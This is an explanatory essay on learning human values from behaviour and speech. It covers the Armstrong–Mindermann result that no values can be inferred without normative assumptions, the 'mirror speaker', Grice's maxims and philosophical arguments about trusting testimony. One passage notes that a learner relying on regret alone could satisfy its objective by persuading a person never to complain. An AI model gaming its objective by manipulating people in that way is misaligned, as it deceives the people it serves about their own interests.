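# Assuming honest and cooperative speakers when learning human values from language

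## Why actions alone do not reveal values, and what assumptions about speakers add

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical description of what is good and bad in each situation, and searches for behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. It is useful for the many jobs, such as scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what reward function a programmer should write. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travelers' route preferences. Recommendations based on those preferences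 improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Inferring values from actions requires a premise about how people get from wanting something to doing it. We can infer that a driver who takes the coast road probably likes the view only if we assume that she knew about the motorway and was not lost. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but real people also make systematic errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Every usable model is therefore partly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred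 reward.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that we cannot learn both people's values and their errors from their behavior without further assumptions.

### The planner–reward pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π when p(R) = π, meaning the pair predicts exactly what the person does.

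Suppose that every payday Dana can either save $200 or spend it, and she always spends it. She may like what the money buys and be acting sensibly, or she may want to save but give in whenever there is cash in her account. Both explanations predict the same spending, but a financial assistant meant to serve her would let her spend the money in the first case and lock it away in the second.

Watching Dana for longer does not resolve the ambiguity about her values. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains even when the observer knows her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. More observation would help if the assistant could assume that she chooses well. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for agents who do, behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant.

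### Any values fit any behavior

Their basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Dana might value savings, shoes, or something unrelated to money, and a planner that turns any of these values into spending $200 on payday fits her record perfectly, so observation alone puts no restriction on R.

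This matters for anyone who acts on a guess. Define the regret of a policy σ under R as the shortfall between the best achievable value and the value that σ achieves: Reg(σ, R) = V\*(R) − V(σ, R). Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied corrupted reward signals. For any policy σ that the assistant might adopt,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R).

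Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. By the theorem, Dana's actions so far do not rule out that reward function.

So far this is unsurprising. Results of this type, known as no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force once the learner prefers simple explanations to contrived ones, and the pigeon story is certainly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that the preference for simplicity fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and they exhibit three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

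- **The indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0).** The planner returns π regardless of its input, and the reward is zero everywhere. Dana wants nothing at all, and spends.
- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever was done, (p_g, R_π).** R_π gives 1 to the action Dana takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, and p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Dana wants to do precisely what she does at every moment, down to forgetting her PIN.
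- **The negative of the greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π).** The negative of a planner acts on a reward function as the original would act on its opposite: −p(R) = p(−R). Dana detests everything she does and unfailingly picks the worst option.

Every compatible pair contains the policy, because running p on R produces π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π itself. The absurd pairs are simple because each needs only π and a few lines of code for either a zero reward, or a test of whether an action matches π and a loop that finds the maximum. They are therefore all within a small constant of the minimum length. In econometrics, Rawat and Rust describe a close analogue of the greedy pair, a "trivial estimator" that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. It fits any behavior perfectly and makes that behavior optimal, but it generally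 differs from the true reward.

A realistic description of Dana (hopeless with money, sensible about her health, too easily swayed by an opening price) could still be chosen if it were as short as the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, though they call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. A realistic description has to record the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways people more when they are pricing chocolate than when they are pricing wine. It also has to separate biases from preferences, and different cultures, or the same person on different days, draw that line differently. This disagreement suggests that Dana's conduct alone does not determine where the line falls.

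### The sign flip

One part of the argument does not depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing both the values and the way of pursuing them leaves every prediction unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. So whichever pair describes Dana correctly, another pair of almost the same length assigns her the opposite values. Even if human psychology is fundamentally simple, simplicity does not help us choose between them.

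The flipped pair is ridiculous as an account of Dana's whole life, since it has her failing at everything she cares about, but as an account of payday alone it describes ordinary weakness of will. Opposite values can also explain the same action when the person is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table, deciding whether to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the odds that his hand is weak. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is strong. The two reward functions are exact negatives in that hand, but Alice rationally calls under either one because her belief about Bob's cards also differs.

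### How far the result reaches

Complexity depends on the programming language, and favoring simplicity would pick out the true description of Dana in a language that gave it a one-character code. But somebody would have to know the description already to design that language. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that penalizing slow programs as well as long ones does not rule out the absurd pairs, although for the two greedy pairs they must let the planner read the reward function's source code. Introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and is only suggestive for the techniques that machine learning uses to favor simple models, since it does not clearly extend to them.

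A commenter on the same post objected that a few obvious constraints would be enough. For example, if someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when she could have stabbed herself, that is evidence against any reward function that favors stabbing. Armstrong agreed that such constraints eliminate the absurd pairs on the list, but replied that many others remain, many of them simpler than the true one. The commenter has a point, because the theorem shows that some assumption is necessary but not how strong it must be. However, the sandwich example also relies on an assumption, that people with knives are roughly competent at getting what they want.

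*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that reward functions can represent human values at all, partly because people construct their preferences as they go. Dana, for example, may have no settled view on saving until somebody asks her. That would make the learner's task harder, because there would be no existing true R to discover, and asking her would help form her preferences.

### Normative assumptions, and speech as one source of them

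A normative assumption distinguishes between planner–reward pairs that observing behavior cannot tell apart. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for one to David Hume's argument that statements about what is never imply statements about what ought to be. People evidently make such assumptions all the time. Dana's friends see only her behavior, yet they may well agree on whether she is weak-willed or enjoys shopping. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Normative assumptions*, gives "stated regret is accurate" as an example. If Dana says on the 20th of the month that she should not have spent the money, a learner that makes this assumption counts the spending as a mistake.

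Assumptions about speakers are normative assumptions of this kind. The learner needs them even when people state their values, because talk is behavior too. If Dana says "I want to save more," her policy already includes those words, and every compatible pair predicts them. Under the greedy pair she says them because she wants to say them at that moment, while under a flipped pair she says them despite wanting the reverse. The learner can use her words as evidence about R only if it adopts a speaker model, a probability distribution over what she would say given her values, her beliefs and her situation. For instance, if the learner assumes that her reports about her own values are true, it can rule out the flipped pair, because that pair makes her statement false.

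*Normative assumptions* considers teaching a learner how far to trust speakers by training it on a database of labeled lies and half-truths, but objects that the labels are more human statements, which need the same trust as the originals. Claims about ordinary facts can be checked another way. If Dana says she has $60 left, her bank balance will show whether she is right, but there is no similar record of what she values.

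### Sincere, correct, informative, helpful

"Assume people are honest" can mean several things, and proposals for learning from speech differ in which of these meanings they require. Dana can have any one of the four properties below and lack another.

| Property | Meaning | A statement that has it | What the statement lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The speaker believes it | "I don't care about money." Dana believes this, but lies awake over her balance. | Correctness |
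| Correct | It is true | "I want to save." She says it to end an argument with her mother and thinks she is fibbing. She does want to. | Sincerity |
| Informative | It gives the listener more accurate beliefs | A full list of the shops she visited, when her adviser asked whether to lock away next month's $200. | Helpfulness |
| Helpful | It leads the listener to act well | "I'm broke." She has $60, which she needs for the train, and her friend suggests a walk where he had planned a dinner. | Correctness and sincerity |

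A statement can also be sincere and correct but uninformative, such as "I'd like to have enough money." A learner that relies on the truth of what people report about their values needs those reports to be both sincere and correct, and the first row of the table is the problem case for it. A learner that draws conclusions from Dana's choice of words, including what she left out, needs her to have been trying to inform or help.

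The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of that kind of effort in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation generally follow a cooperative principle, which means they contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at each point. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims and illustrated each group with an example from practical work.

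- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A helper who hears that a car repair needs four screws should hand over four, and neither two nor six.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- **Relation:** be relevant. Someone mixing a cake does not want a good book, or even an oven cloth yet.
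- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity. A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

These maxims let a listener learn more than a speaker literally says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats one of Grice's examples, in which a driver remarks that he is low on gas and is told there is a station around the corner. The reply does not state that the station is open, but it would be irrelevant otherwise, so the driver can infer that the other person thinks it is. If Dana's adviser asks what she is saving and she answers that she has a pension at work, the adviser can infer that she is probably saving nothing else.

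Grice's maxim of Quality is closest to sincerity, since a speaker can follow both of its specific rules and still be wrong. Grice suspected that one of those rules, against saying what one believes false, might not belong on the list, because the other maxims apply only once a speaker has met it. The maxim of Quantity concerns informativeness. On helpfulness, Grice conceded that he had framed the maxims as though people talked only to exchange information, and that the scheme should also cover influencing what others do.

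Grice recognized that speakers do not always follow the maxims. They may quietly break one and mislead the listener, or openly decline to cooperate. Two maxims may also conflict, as when a full answer would require saying more than the speaker has evidence for, or a speaker may break one so blatantly that the listener looks for a further meaning. Grice thought it was simply an empirical fact that people mostly cooperate. He hoped to show that cooperating is also reasonable, but was uncertain whether he could. For a learner of values, the empirical claim is less secure than it sounds, because most of the everyday evidence for it concerns things a listener can check directly, such as screws and gas stations.

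Some researchers take sincere reports about values as true. Others model speakers as choosing their words to inform or help, an idea that rational speech act models express mathematically. Critics of both approaches want to assume less about why people speak, or to check what people say against what they do.

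## The case for taking sincere value reports as true

A learner of human values needs some normative assumption, so it is fair to judge each one against the alternatives. The usual alternative is that people choose well apart from random mistakes, which we know to be false. The assumption that people's sincere reports of their values are true can be stated in one sentence and applies to anything people can talk about. People also already rely on it heavily to work out what others want. Armstrong explored this idea in two 2017 posts, both titled *Normative assumptions*. The first is about regret, which Armstrong chose because people seem to define their own values partly by what they regret. In the second, Armstrong asks why a learner should stop at regret when it could simply ask people what they want.

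### A sword, an iPhone and one remark

In Armstrong's example, someone receives a gift, which is equally likely to be a sword or an iPhone. She then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift." She has no say over which gift arrives, so the remark is her only choice. Her reward function has four terms, each weighted by a constant that can be positive or negative:

- **α** is how much more she values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
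- **β** is how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy," whatever she received.
- **γ** is her extra liking for saying "happy" when she has the sword.
- **δ** is her extra liking for saying "happy" when she has the iPhone.

In the last three terms, her remarks count only as actions, like whistling. She may like or dislike saying the words, but the learner does not yet attach any meaning to them.

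Suppose she says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the iPhone. Armstrong allows two planners, a rational one (p) under which she always picks the option that is best for her, and an anti-rational one (−p) under which she always picks the worst. If she is rational, saying "happy" about the sword must be at least as good for her as saying "unhappy," so β + γ ≥ 0. Saying "unhappy" about the iPhone must likewise be at least as good for her as saying "happy," so β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. If she is anti-rational, both inequalities reverse, so γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

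The post states only these final conditions, and a reader pointed out that they do not follow as written. Each constant multiplies a reward term, and if the terms can be any size, her behavior constrains only the product of each constant and its term. Armstrong replied that he had normalized the terms to 1 or 0, so the size of any nonzero product depends only on its constant. The conditions do follow under that convention.

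Neither condition mentions α. Nothing she does affects which gift she gets, so her behavior is compatible with any preference between them. Now add the assumption that her remarks about gifts are accurate. She is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone, so α ≥ 0, and two families of explanations remain:

(p, R) with γ ≥ −β ≥ δ and α ≥ 0

(−p, R) with γ ≤ −β ≤ δ and α ≥ 0

The assumption determines the sign of α but not its size, so a friend now knows which gift to buy her but not how much to spend.

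The second family contains an odd character. She wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and bungles the lie. Set α = 10, β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 1. When she gets the sword she would be better off calling herself unhappy, but she picks the worse option and tells the truth. With β at zero, she is one of four people who would make exactly the same remarks:

| She prefers | Planner | What she wants to do | What she does |
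|---|---|---|---|
| The sword | p | Tell the truth | Tells the truth |
| The sword | −p | Lie | Bungles the lie and tells the truth |
| The iPhone | p | Lie | Lies |
| The iPhone | −p | Tell the truth | Bungles it and says something false |

Assuming that the speaker's remarks are correct rules out the two people who prefer the iPhone, but not the bungling liar, whose remarks are true. To rule out the liar, the learner must also assume that people are sincere. That is a claim about why people speak, and the remarks alone cannot support it. It also covers only what the speaker says. She might still be hopeless at getting swords, a possibility that Armstrong tests by adding repeated attempts to get one.

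### The mirror speaker

The learner in this example could infer nothing about α from the remarks until it assumed they were accurate. The same is true of speech in general because of how the sign flip is defined.

Write a speaker model as S(u | R, b, c), where u is the remark, R the speaker's values, b her beliefs and c her situation. Define its mirror S′ as the speaker who talks, whatever her values, exactly as the original speaker would talk if she had the opposite values:

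S′(u | R, b, c) = S(u | −R, b, c)

If S describes people who say "I want to save" when they want to save, S′ describes people who say it when they want to spend. Now give the mirror speaker the flipped values:

S′(u | −R, b, c) = S(u | −(−R), b, c) = S(u | R, b, c)

Her words therefore have the same probabilities as the original speaker's. Her deeds match too, because −p(−R) = p(R). So (−p, −R) with S′ predicts everything that (p, R) with S predicts, and no conversation can shift the odds between them:

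P(p, R, S | data) / P(−p, −R, S′ | data) = P(p, R, S) / P(−p, −R, S′)

The learner ends with the same ratio it started with for any S, whether the speaker is blunt, tactful or confused. If someone asks Dana whether she really meant it, her "yes" is another utterance that both accounts predict equally well. A preference for simplicity does not help either, since the mirror speaker adds only one minus sign.

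The mirror account can also be ordinary. Dana says she wants to save, but she spends her $200 every payday. She could be honest and weak-willed, or, on the mirror account, she could like spending, be good at it, and tell people the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers a learner that can also read psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. One of the simplest explanations of the data is still that people are fully rational and that their writing consists of "speech acts," like a dishonest politician's speech, whose literal content nobody should take as information. Adding every human's behavior does not change this. Greater intelligence would not help either, because the learner would still have no reason to prefer one reading to another.

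Ruling out S′ breaks the symmetry, and this small step can have large effects. If S and S′ were the only candidates, everything Dana said would help narrow her values down to one reward function and its exact opposite, and a single yes-or-no assumption would settle which was hers. Armstrong similarly hopes that a few labeled examples of preferences and biases might make the rest of the written literature usable as a source of information. But preferences and biases may be too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them.

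However, there are more possibilities than S and S′. Dana could be a mirror speaker about money and a plain one about her health, with her planner flipped on money alone. Ruling out the complete mirror does not rule out these partial ones, so the learner needs either a separate assumption for each subject or one that covers them all. Much of the appeal of the truthful-report assumption is that it covers every subject.

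### Do reports define values or reveal them?

Because no observation can support a normative assumption, Armstrong concludes in the first *Normative assumptions* post that such assumptions are "part of the definition of the human reward function." On this view, the decision to believe Dana helps settle what counts as her values. It therefore can't be mistaken in the way a thermometer can, since a thermometer measures a temperature that exists whatever the reading. People may still judge that believing her gives a bad definition of her values.

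An example from Armstrong's earlier post *Humans have no values* makes this less strange. A simple agent's whole program is to press button 0 until an outsider presses a switch, then press button 1 until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may want button 0 pressed, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want button 1 pressed, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. The program contains everything there is to know about the agent, yet it fits all three interpretations. If the agent also printed "I like button 0," that statement would need interpreting too.

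A commenter on the regret post objected that Armstrong was presupposing anti-realism about values, the view that there are no facts about values independent of the standards people adopt. A realist can accept all of the mathematics and still hold that Dana either wants to save or does not, because the theorem only limits what we can learn from behavior.

A fuller version of this objection appears in the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong argues that having preferences is an interpretation and not a fact about the world. A commenter compared preferences to temperature. We could assign larger numbers to colder things, and the scale would be about as simple as the usual one, yet some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, the minus signs in (−p, −R) might be a choice of notation, while liking one thing more than another is a real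 mental state. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any particular set of preferences in us. He thought it was enough that people use similar empathy to attribute preferences to one another, and he saw the challenge as getting this capacity into an AI.

I­n my view the temperature analogy

 shows that a gap in the evidence does not prove a gap in the facts, but it leaves the learner no better off. Someone holding a thermometer with no markings has to know that fire is hotter than ice before she can tell which end is which. For values, a normative assumption plays that part, and realists need one as much as anti-realists do.

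In the comments on Rohin Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, another reader doubted that the sign flip describes a real or relevant difference. The reader imagined two business owners, one pursuing profit and the other pursuing losses but failing perfectly. Shah answered that he would disbelieve the second description because he has a strong prior that people pursue what they want. The reader is right that the difference doesn't matter for prediction, but it does matter to a helper who takes over the business and has to choose between making money and losing it.

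In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong replies to the realists that their dispute matters little. He chooses to accept an assumption and they think it is true, but both do so because it fits our intuitions, and both then draw the same conclusions. He is right while the reports look plausible, but the two views have different consequences when one looks wrong. Suppose Dana sincerely says that she doesn't care about money, yet lies awake worrying about her bank balance. A realist can call her report false and build a learner that allows for such errors, but this is impossible if reports alone define values, because then her report can't be false.

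Unstable answers are also a problem for defining values by reports alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, so under a reports-only definition, reordering a questionnaire would change what people value. Armstrong does not adopt that definition. The second *Normative assumptions* post describes a procedure that collects many statements about values, along with statements about those statements, and fits a model to them. He says the output would be of some use as the definition of human values but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases. A reply in the discussion of his 2018 post *Figuring out what Alice wants* is closer to the realist picture, because it treats stated preferences as one of several methods for finding the more basic components that define a person's preferences.

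*Using lying to detect human values*, also from 2018, offers perhaps the best defense of sincere reports. Armstrong argues that people carry a model of their own values, and that we use this self-model to define those values. If so, a sincere report that expresses the self-model is correct by definition, and the learner only has to guard against lies. He suggests training an AI to detect lies about facts, then applying it to statements about values, assuming that both kinds of lying look alike. This would expose a mirror speaker who hesitates or grimaces as she misstates her values.

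A commenter replied that most people who claim values they plainly lack are not lying. They believe that they are kind and love animals, and they overlook their own conduct, so they would pass a lie detector test. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether people's self-models define their values. If they do, these people really do love animals and merely treat them badly.

### When to believe what people say

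Armstrong mainly worries that the assumption holds only in some contexts. The person with the iPhone may be speaking in private, speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given it to her, or talking about a different gift. Even a general statement about values takes background knowledge to interpret. Armstrong quotes a remark attributed to Herodotus that civil strife is worse than war and war worse than peace, and notes that a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had experienced, and how warfare has changed since.

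The obvious repair, believing people only in suitable contexts, makes the assumption less simple because those contexts have to be listed. This matters because the assumption was meant to make a preference for simple explanations useful again. If people's reports are always accurate and their actions consistently fit what they say they want, the simplest explanation is that they are mostly rational. But if the learner can make exceptions, it can dismiss a remark that doesn't fit its explanation as easily as it could dismiss an ill-fitting purchase as a bias.

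For example, Dana tells her adviser that she wants to save, and tells her friends that she would rather enjoy her money. One rule is to believe what people tell their advisers, because people show off to friends. Another is to believe what people tell their friends, because people want advisers to think they are responsible. The rules are about equally short and give Dana opposite values, and neither conversation contains evidence for one rule over the other. Under either rule, Dana is a partial mirror speaker, but whether her statements are reversed depends on the audience instead of the subject.

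Armstrong suggests asking people when expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, and assuming that their answers are correct. This still requires trusting people's judgments of sincerity, as his objection to labeled databases of lies implies, but it could help if people agree more about when others are sincere than about what they value. He also suggests looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. The second *Normative assumptions* post proposes that people teach the system to recognize the main human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it interprets their answers. Armstrong grants that these lessons are human answers too, but argues that some answers are more useful to a learner than others.

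Even in a suitable context, a report may carry little information. One commenter imagined a person with a disorder that makes her regret every choice, so her regret reveals nothing about which option she preferred. Armstrong adds that a learner relying on regret alone would become a "regret-minimiser." It could satisfy its definition of Dana's values by persuading her never to complain, so he wants other normative assumptions to balance this one.

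The list of suitable contexts might turn out shorter than Armstrong first feared. His 2019 post *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short procedure that searches an agent's source code for one component that computes a reward and another that uses that reward to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the reward, which can be far more complex than the procedure. A short rule about speech, such as believing what people say in private to someone with no stake in the answer, might likewise reveal their values in detail. But Armstrong's procedure works only on agents whose code is suitably organized, and he notes that it would return zero for a human brain. Whether any short rule can identify people's values from their speech remains an open question.

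## The philosophical case for and against trusting people about their own values

Philosophers have long argued about when we may believe what other people tell us, which they call testimony. The term covers a stranger's directions as well as a witness's statement in court. Most of the debate concerns facts about the world, and little of it concerns values. But people's reports of their own values are also testimony, so a good argument for trusting testimony in general would support assuming that those reports are truthful, provided the argument still holds when speakers describe what they want.

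Suppose a stranger in an unfamiliar city tells you that your hotel is three blocks away. Non-reductionists hold that you may believe her unless you have reason to doubt her. Reductionists hold that you also need positive reasons to think she is reliable, and that these must come from your own perception, memory and inference.

### Trusting without evidence

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the classic defense of default trust in 1764, in a work reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He believed that God had given people two matching dispositions. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and say what we really think, and the principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others tell us. Reid wrote that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people speak the truth naturally and lie only for some further purpose. He supported the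 principle of credulity by pointing to children. If people learned to trust through reasoning and experience, he argued, infants would believe nobody and the most experienced adults would believe the most. Instead, children believe everything they are told and grow more careful as they encounter lies.

This argument is about where trust comes from, and an innate disposition can still be unsound. The principle of veracity also supports only the claim that Dana is sincere about her values, not that she is right about them. Reid did see why a learner cannot begin by asking speakers whether they are honest, remarking that nobody sensible thinks of "taking a man's own word for his honesty."

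According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady argued in his 1992 book *Testimony* that speakers must be mostly reliable, because a public language would otherwise be impossible. A child learns the word "bitter" by hearing it when something tastes bitter. Among habitual liars, she would hear it used for honey and bread as often as for coffee, and would never learn what it means. Since children do learn languages, most of the people around them cannot be habitual liars.

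That argument is persuasive for words like "bitter," which a child can compare with what she tastes. It is much weaker for things people talk about once they have the words. Anyone can learn the vocabulary of astrology, although most of what astrologers say with it is false. A child probably learns "want" much as she learns "bitter," from people who say they want the juice and then drink it, and enough of these uses must be correct for her to pick up the meaning. But Dana's statement that she wants to save is much less simple than those cases, and a community could teach its children what such statements mean even if most of them were false.

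Tyler Burge's defense of default trust is more ambitious, because he derives it from the nature of reason. Burge proposed in 1993 that we are entitled to accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline it runs:

1. An intelligible assertion is a sign that its source is rational.
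2. A rational source mostly has true beliefs, at least in normal conditions.
3. One function of reason is to present the truth to others, whatever the speaker's personal interests, so a rational source is normally sincere.
4. Therefore, an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth.

Graham agrees that people may take one another at face value, but does not think reason alone explains why. His most damaging objection is to the third premise. Burge supports that premise by observing that good reasons for belief do not depend on what the believer would like to be true. A wife who explains away strong evidence that her husband is having an affair is irrational in one respect, even if her happiness depends on doing so. Graham accepts this, but replies that it shows only that reason serves to give each of us true beliefs. Passing those beliefs on to other people is an action, and we act for practical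 reasons. Someone who naps because she wants rest more than fresh air is not being irrational, and it seems that someone who weighs her reasons and decides to lie is not either. *Conspiracies and Lyes*, a philosophical study of testimony, distinguishes testimony from memory on the same grounds, since a speaker can have good reason not to express what she believes.

Graham adds that having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system may produce more false alarms than true ones and still do its job well enough to keep the rabbit alive. He also questions the second premise, because much of what people report comes from perception, and by 2003 Burge himself no longer believed that perception must be reliable, even in normal conditions. With values, it is unclear which faculty Dana would be relying on.

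The argument therefore does not establish that rational speakers are sincere, which matters most when they could gain by misleading the listener. Dana has no motive to mislead a tourist about the way to the station, but she may well want her adviser to think she is prudent.

### Trusting because of evidence

David Hume, the most prominent reductionist, wrote in 1748 that we believe witnesses because we are used to finding that what they say matches reality. But hardly anyone has checked enough reports for this to explain their trust. Coady pointed out that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, yet we believe what we hear about both.

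Elizabeth Fricker thinks we should ask whether a hearer has reason to trust a particular speaker about a particular subject on a particular occasion, not whether testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains why with an example. Your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like, but some of them are probably much less reliable about politics. For some subjects, Fricker allows the hearer to trust by default, as long as the hearer watches for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy.

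The music example is encouraging for a learner of values because it treats a report of personal taste as a model of reliable testimony, but the encyclopedia presents it as obvious and gives no evidence for it. It is also an easy case, since a friend who says she likes jazz has heard jazz, remembers enjoying it, and usually has little to gain by pretending. When Dana says she wants to save, she is describing a preference she has yet to act on. If reliability varies by subject, as Fricker holds, it may also vary between these two reports, and a learner would need separate grounds for trusting each.

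Jennifer Lackey takes a position between the two camps. She imagines someone finding a notebook that aliens have dropped, with an entry in what looks like English about hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe this report, even though the finder has no reason to doubt it, so default trust is too permissive. But strict reductionism seems to leave young children unable to learn from their parents. In Lackey's view, the hearer needs only enough reason to keep trust from being irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable.

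A speaker can be reliable without being sincere. In another of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe it, but she is following good textbooks, so her pupils can learn the truth from her. By this standard, Dana's reports are trustworthy if they tend to be true, and her sincerity matters because it usually makes that more likely.

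Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, offers reductionists a way to gather evidence without presuming that anyone is truthful. A child can test an interpretation and the honesty of speakers together. Let I be the hypothesis that "amer" means bitter, and C the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible. Let O be the observation that a speaker says "amer" on tasting something the child finds bitter, and B the child's other background beliefs. O is more likely if I and C are both true, and it follows that O makes the pair more probable:

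P(O | I & C & B) > P(O | B), so P(I & C | O & B) > P(I & C | B)

As such observations accumulate, the child becomes more confident that she knows what the words mean and that people use them truthfully. Shogenji argues that by the time a child can understand testimony, she already has good evidence for trusting it. She can also test reports indirectly. If she hears that it is snowing in Maine, and trains from Maine arrive with snow on their roofs, she has further evidence that testimony is credible.

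The inequality is correct, but it doesn't follow that C on its own becomes more probable. Suppose instead that "amer" means not bitter (I′) and that speakers always assert the opposite of what they believe (C′). These speakers would also say "amer" on tasting something bitter. If this rival pair predicts O exactly as well as the original pair, observing O doesn't change the odds between honest speakers and perfect inverters, as with Dana and her mirror speaker. Shogenji could reply that if everyone calls bitter things "amer," then "amer" means bitter, and the supposed inverters are telling the truth. That is a good answer for a word that a whole community uses in the same way, but it doesn't help with Dana, because millions of other English speakers settle what "save" and "want" mean, and she can use those words to say something false about herself.

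A learner also cannot test Dana's reports about her values the way the child tests reports of snow, because her spending is evidence of those values only if she generally does what she wants.

### What a shared language requires

According to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson held that a common language presupposes generally truthful speech. If they are right, truthfulness is part of what gives words their meaning, and a learner that understands English already has some reason to trust its speakers.

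Lewis developed his account in *Convention* (1969) and in a later essay, *Languages and Language*. He treats a language as an assignment of meanings to sentences, where a sentence's meaning determines the conditions under which it is true. There are endlessly many such assignments, and one of them is the language of a particular population if that population has a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. Speakers are truthful in a language if they try to say only what is true in it, and so avoid sentences they do not believe. Hearers are trusting if they tend to believe the sentences they hear.

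Lewis uses "convention" to mean a regularity in behavior, such as driving on the left. Almost everyone conforms and expects others to conform, and that expectation gives each person a reason to do the same. People prefer that everyone conform, although a different regularity would have worked as well, and all of this is common knowledge. In language, a shared interest in communicating keeps the convention going.

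Someone who sincerely misdescribes her own values has not broken this convention, because she is trying to say what is true. It also allows for exceptions, and value reports could be a large class of them. Let s be the share of all assertions that report the speaker's values, v the share of those reports that are true, and f the share of all other assertions that are true. The overall share of true assertions is

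t = sv + (1 − s)f

Suppose 5 percent of people's assertions are value reports, and 97 percent of the rest are true. Then about 92 percent of assertions are true even if every value report is false. So we can infer almost nothing about v from the claim that most of what people say is true.

Lewis's account suggests that truthfulness depends on speaker and hearer both wanting the message to get through. Dana wants a waiter to know what she would like for lunch, but she may not want her adviser to know how little she cares about her pension. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that AI systems cannot be robustly aligned with human values without linguistic communication, partly because people rely on it to coordinate complicated goals. That could be true even if people often misreport their goals.

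Davidson's argument starts with an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences she accepts as true, and in what circumstances. But what she accepts depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, and he knows neither. Under Davidson's principle of charity, he assumes that she is mostly right, by his own standards, and mostly consistent, and then works out what her words must mean. Davidson thought it would be impossible to interpret her without this assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes Coady's argument about learning a language as Davidsonian.

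Charity also applies to conduct, because the interpreter must find the speaker's actions broadly reasonable given her beliefs and desires. This makes it a normative assumption strong enough to rule out the complete sign flip. But charity applies to a person as a whole and allows for particular failings. Dana may be weak-willed about saving, or she may misreport what she wants. Either way, she has one failing in a life that otherwise makes sense, so charity gives the interpreter no reason to prefer one account over the other.

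### Whether people know what they value

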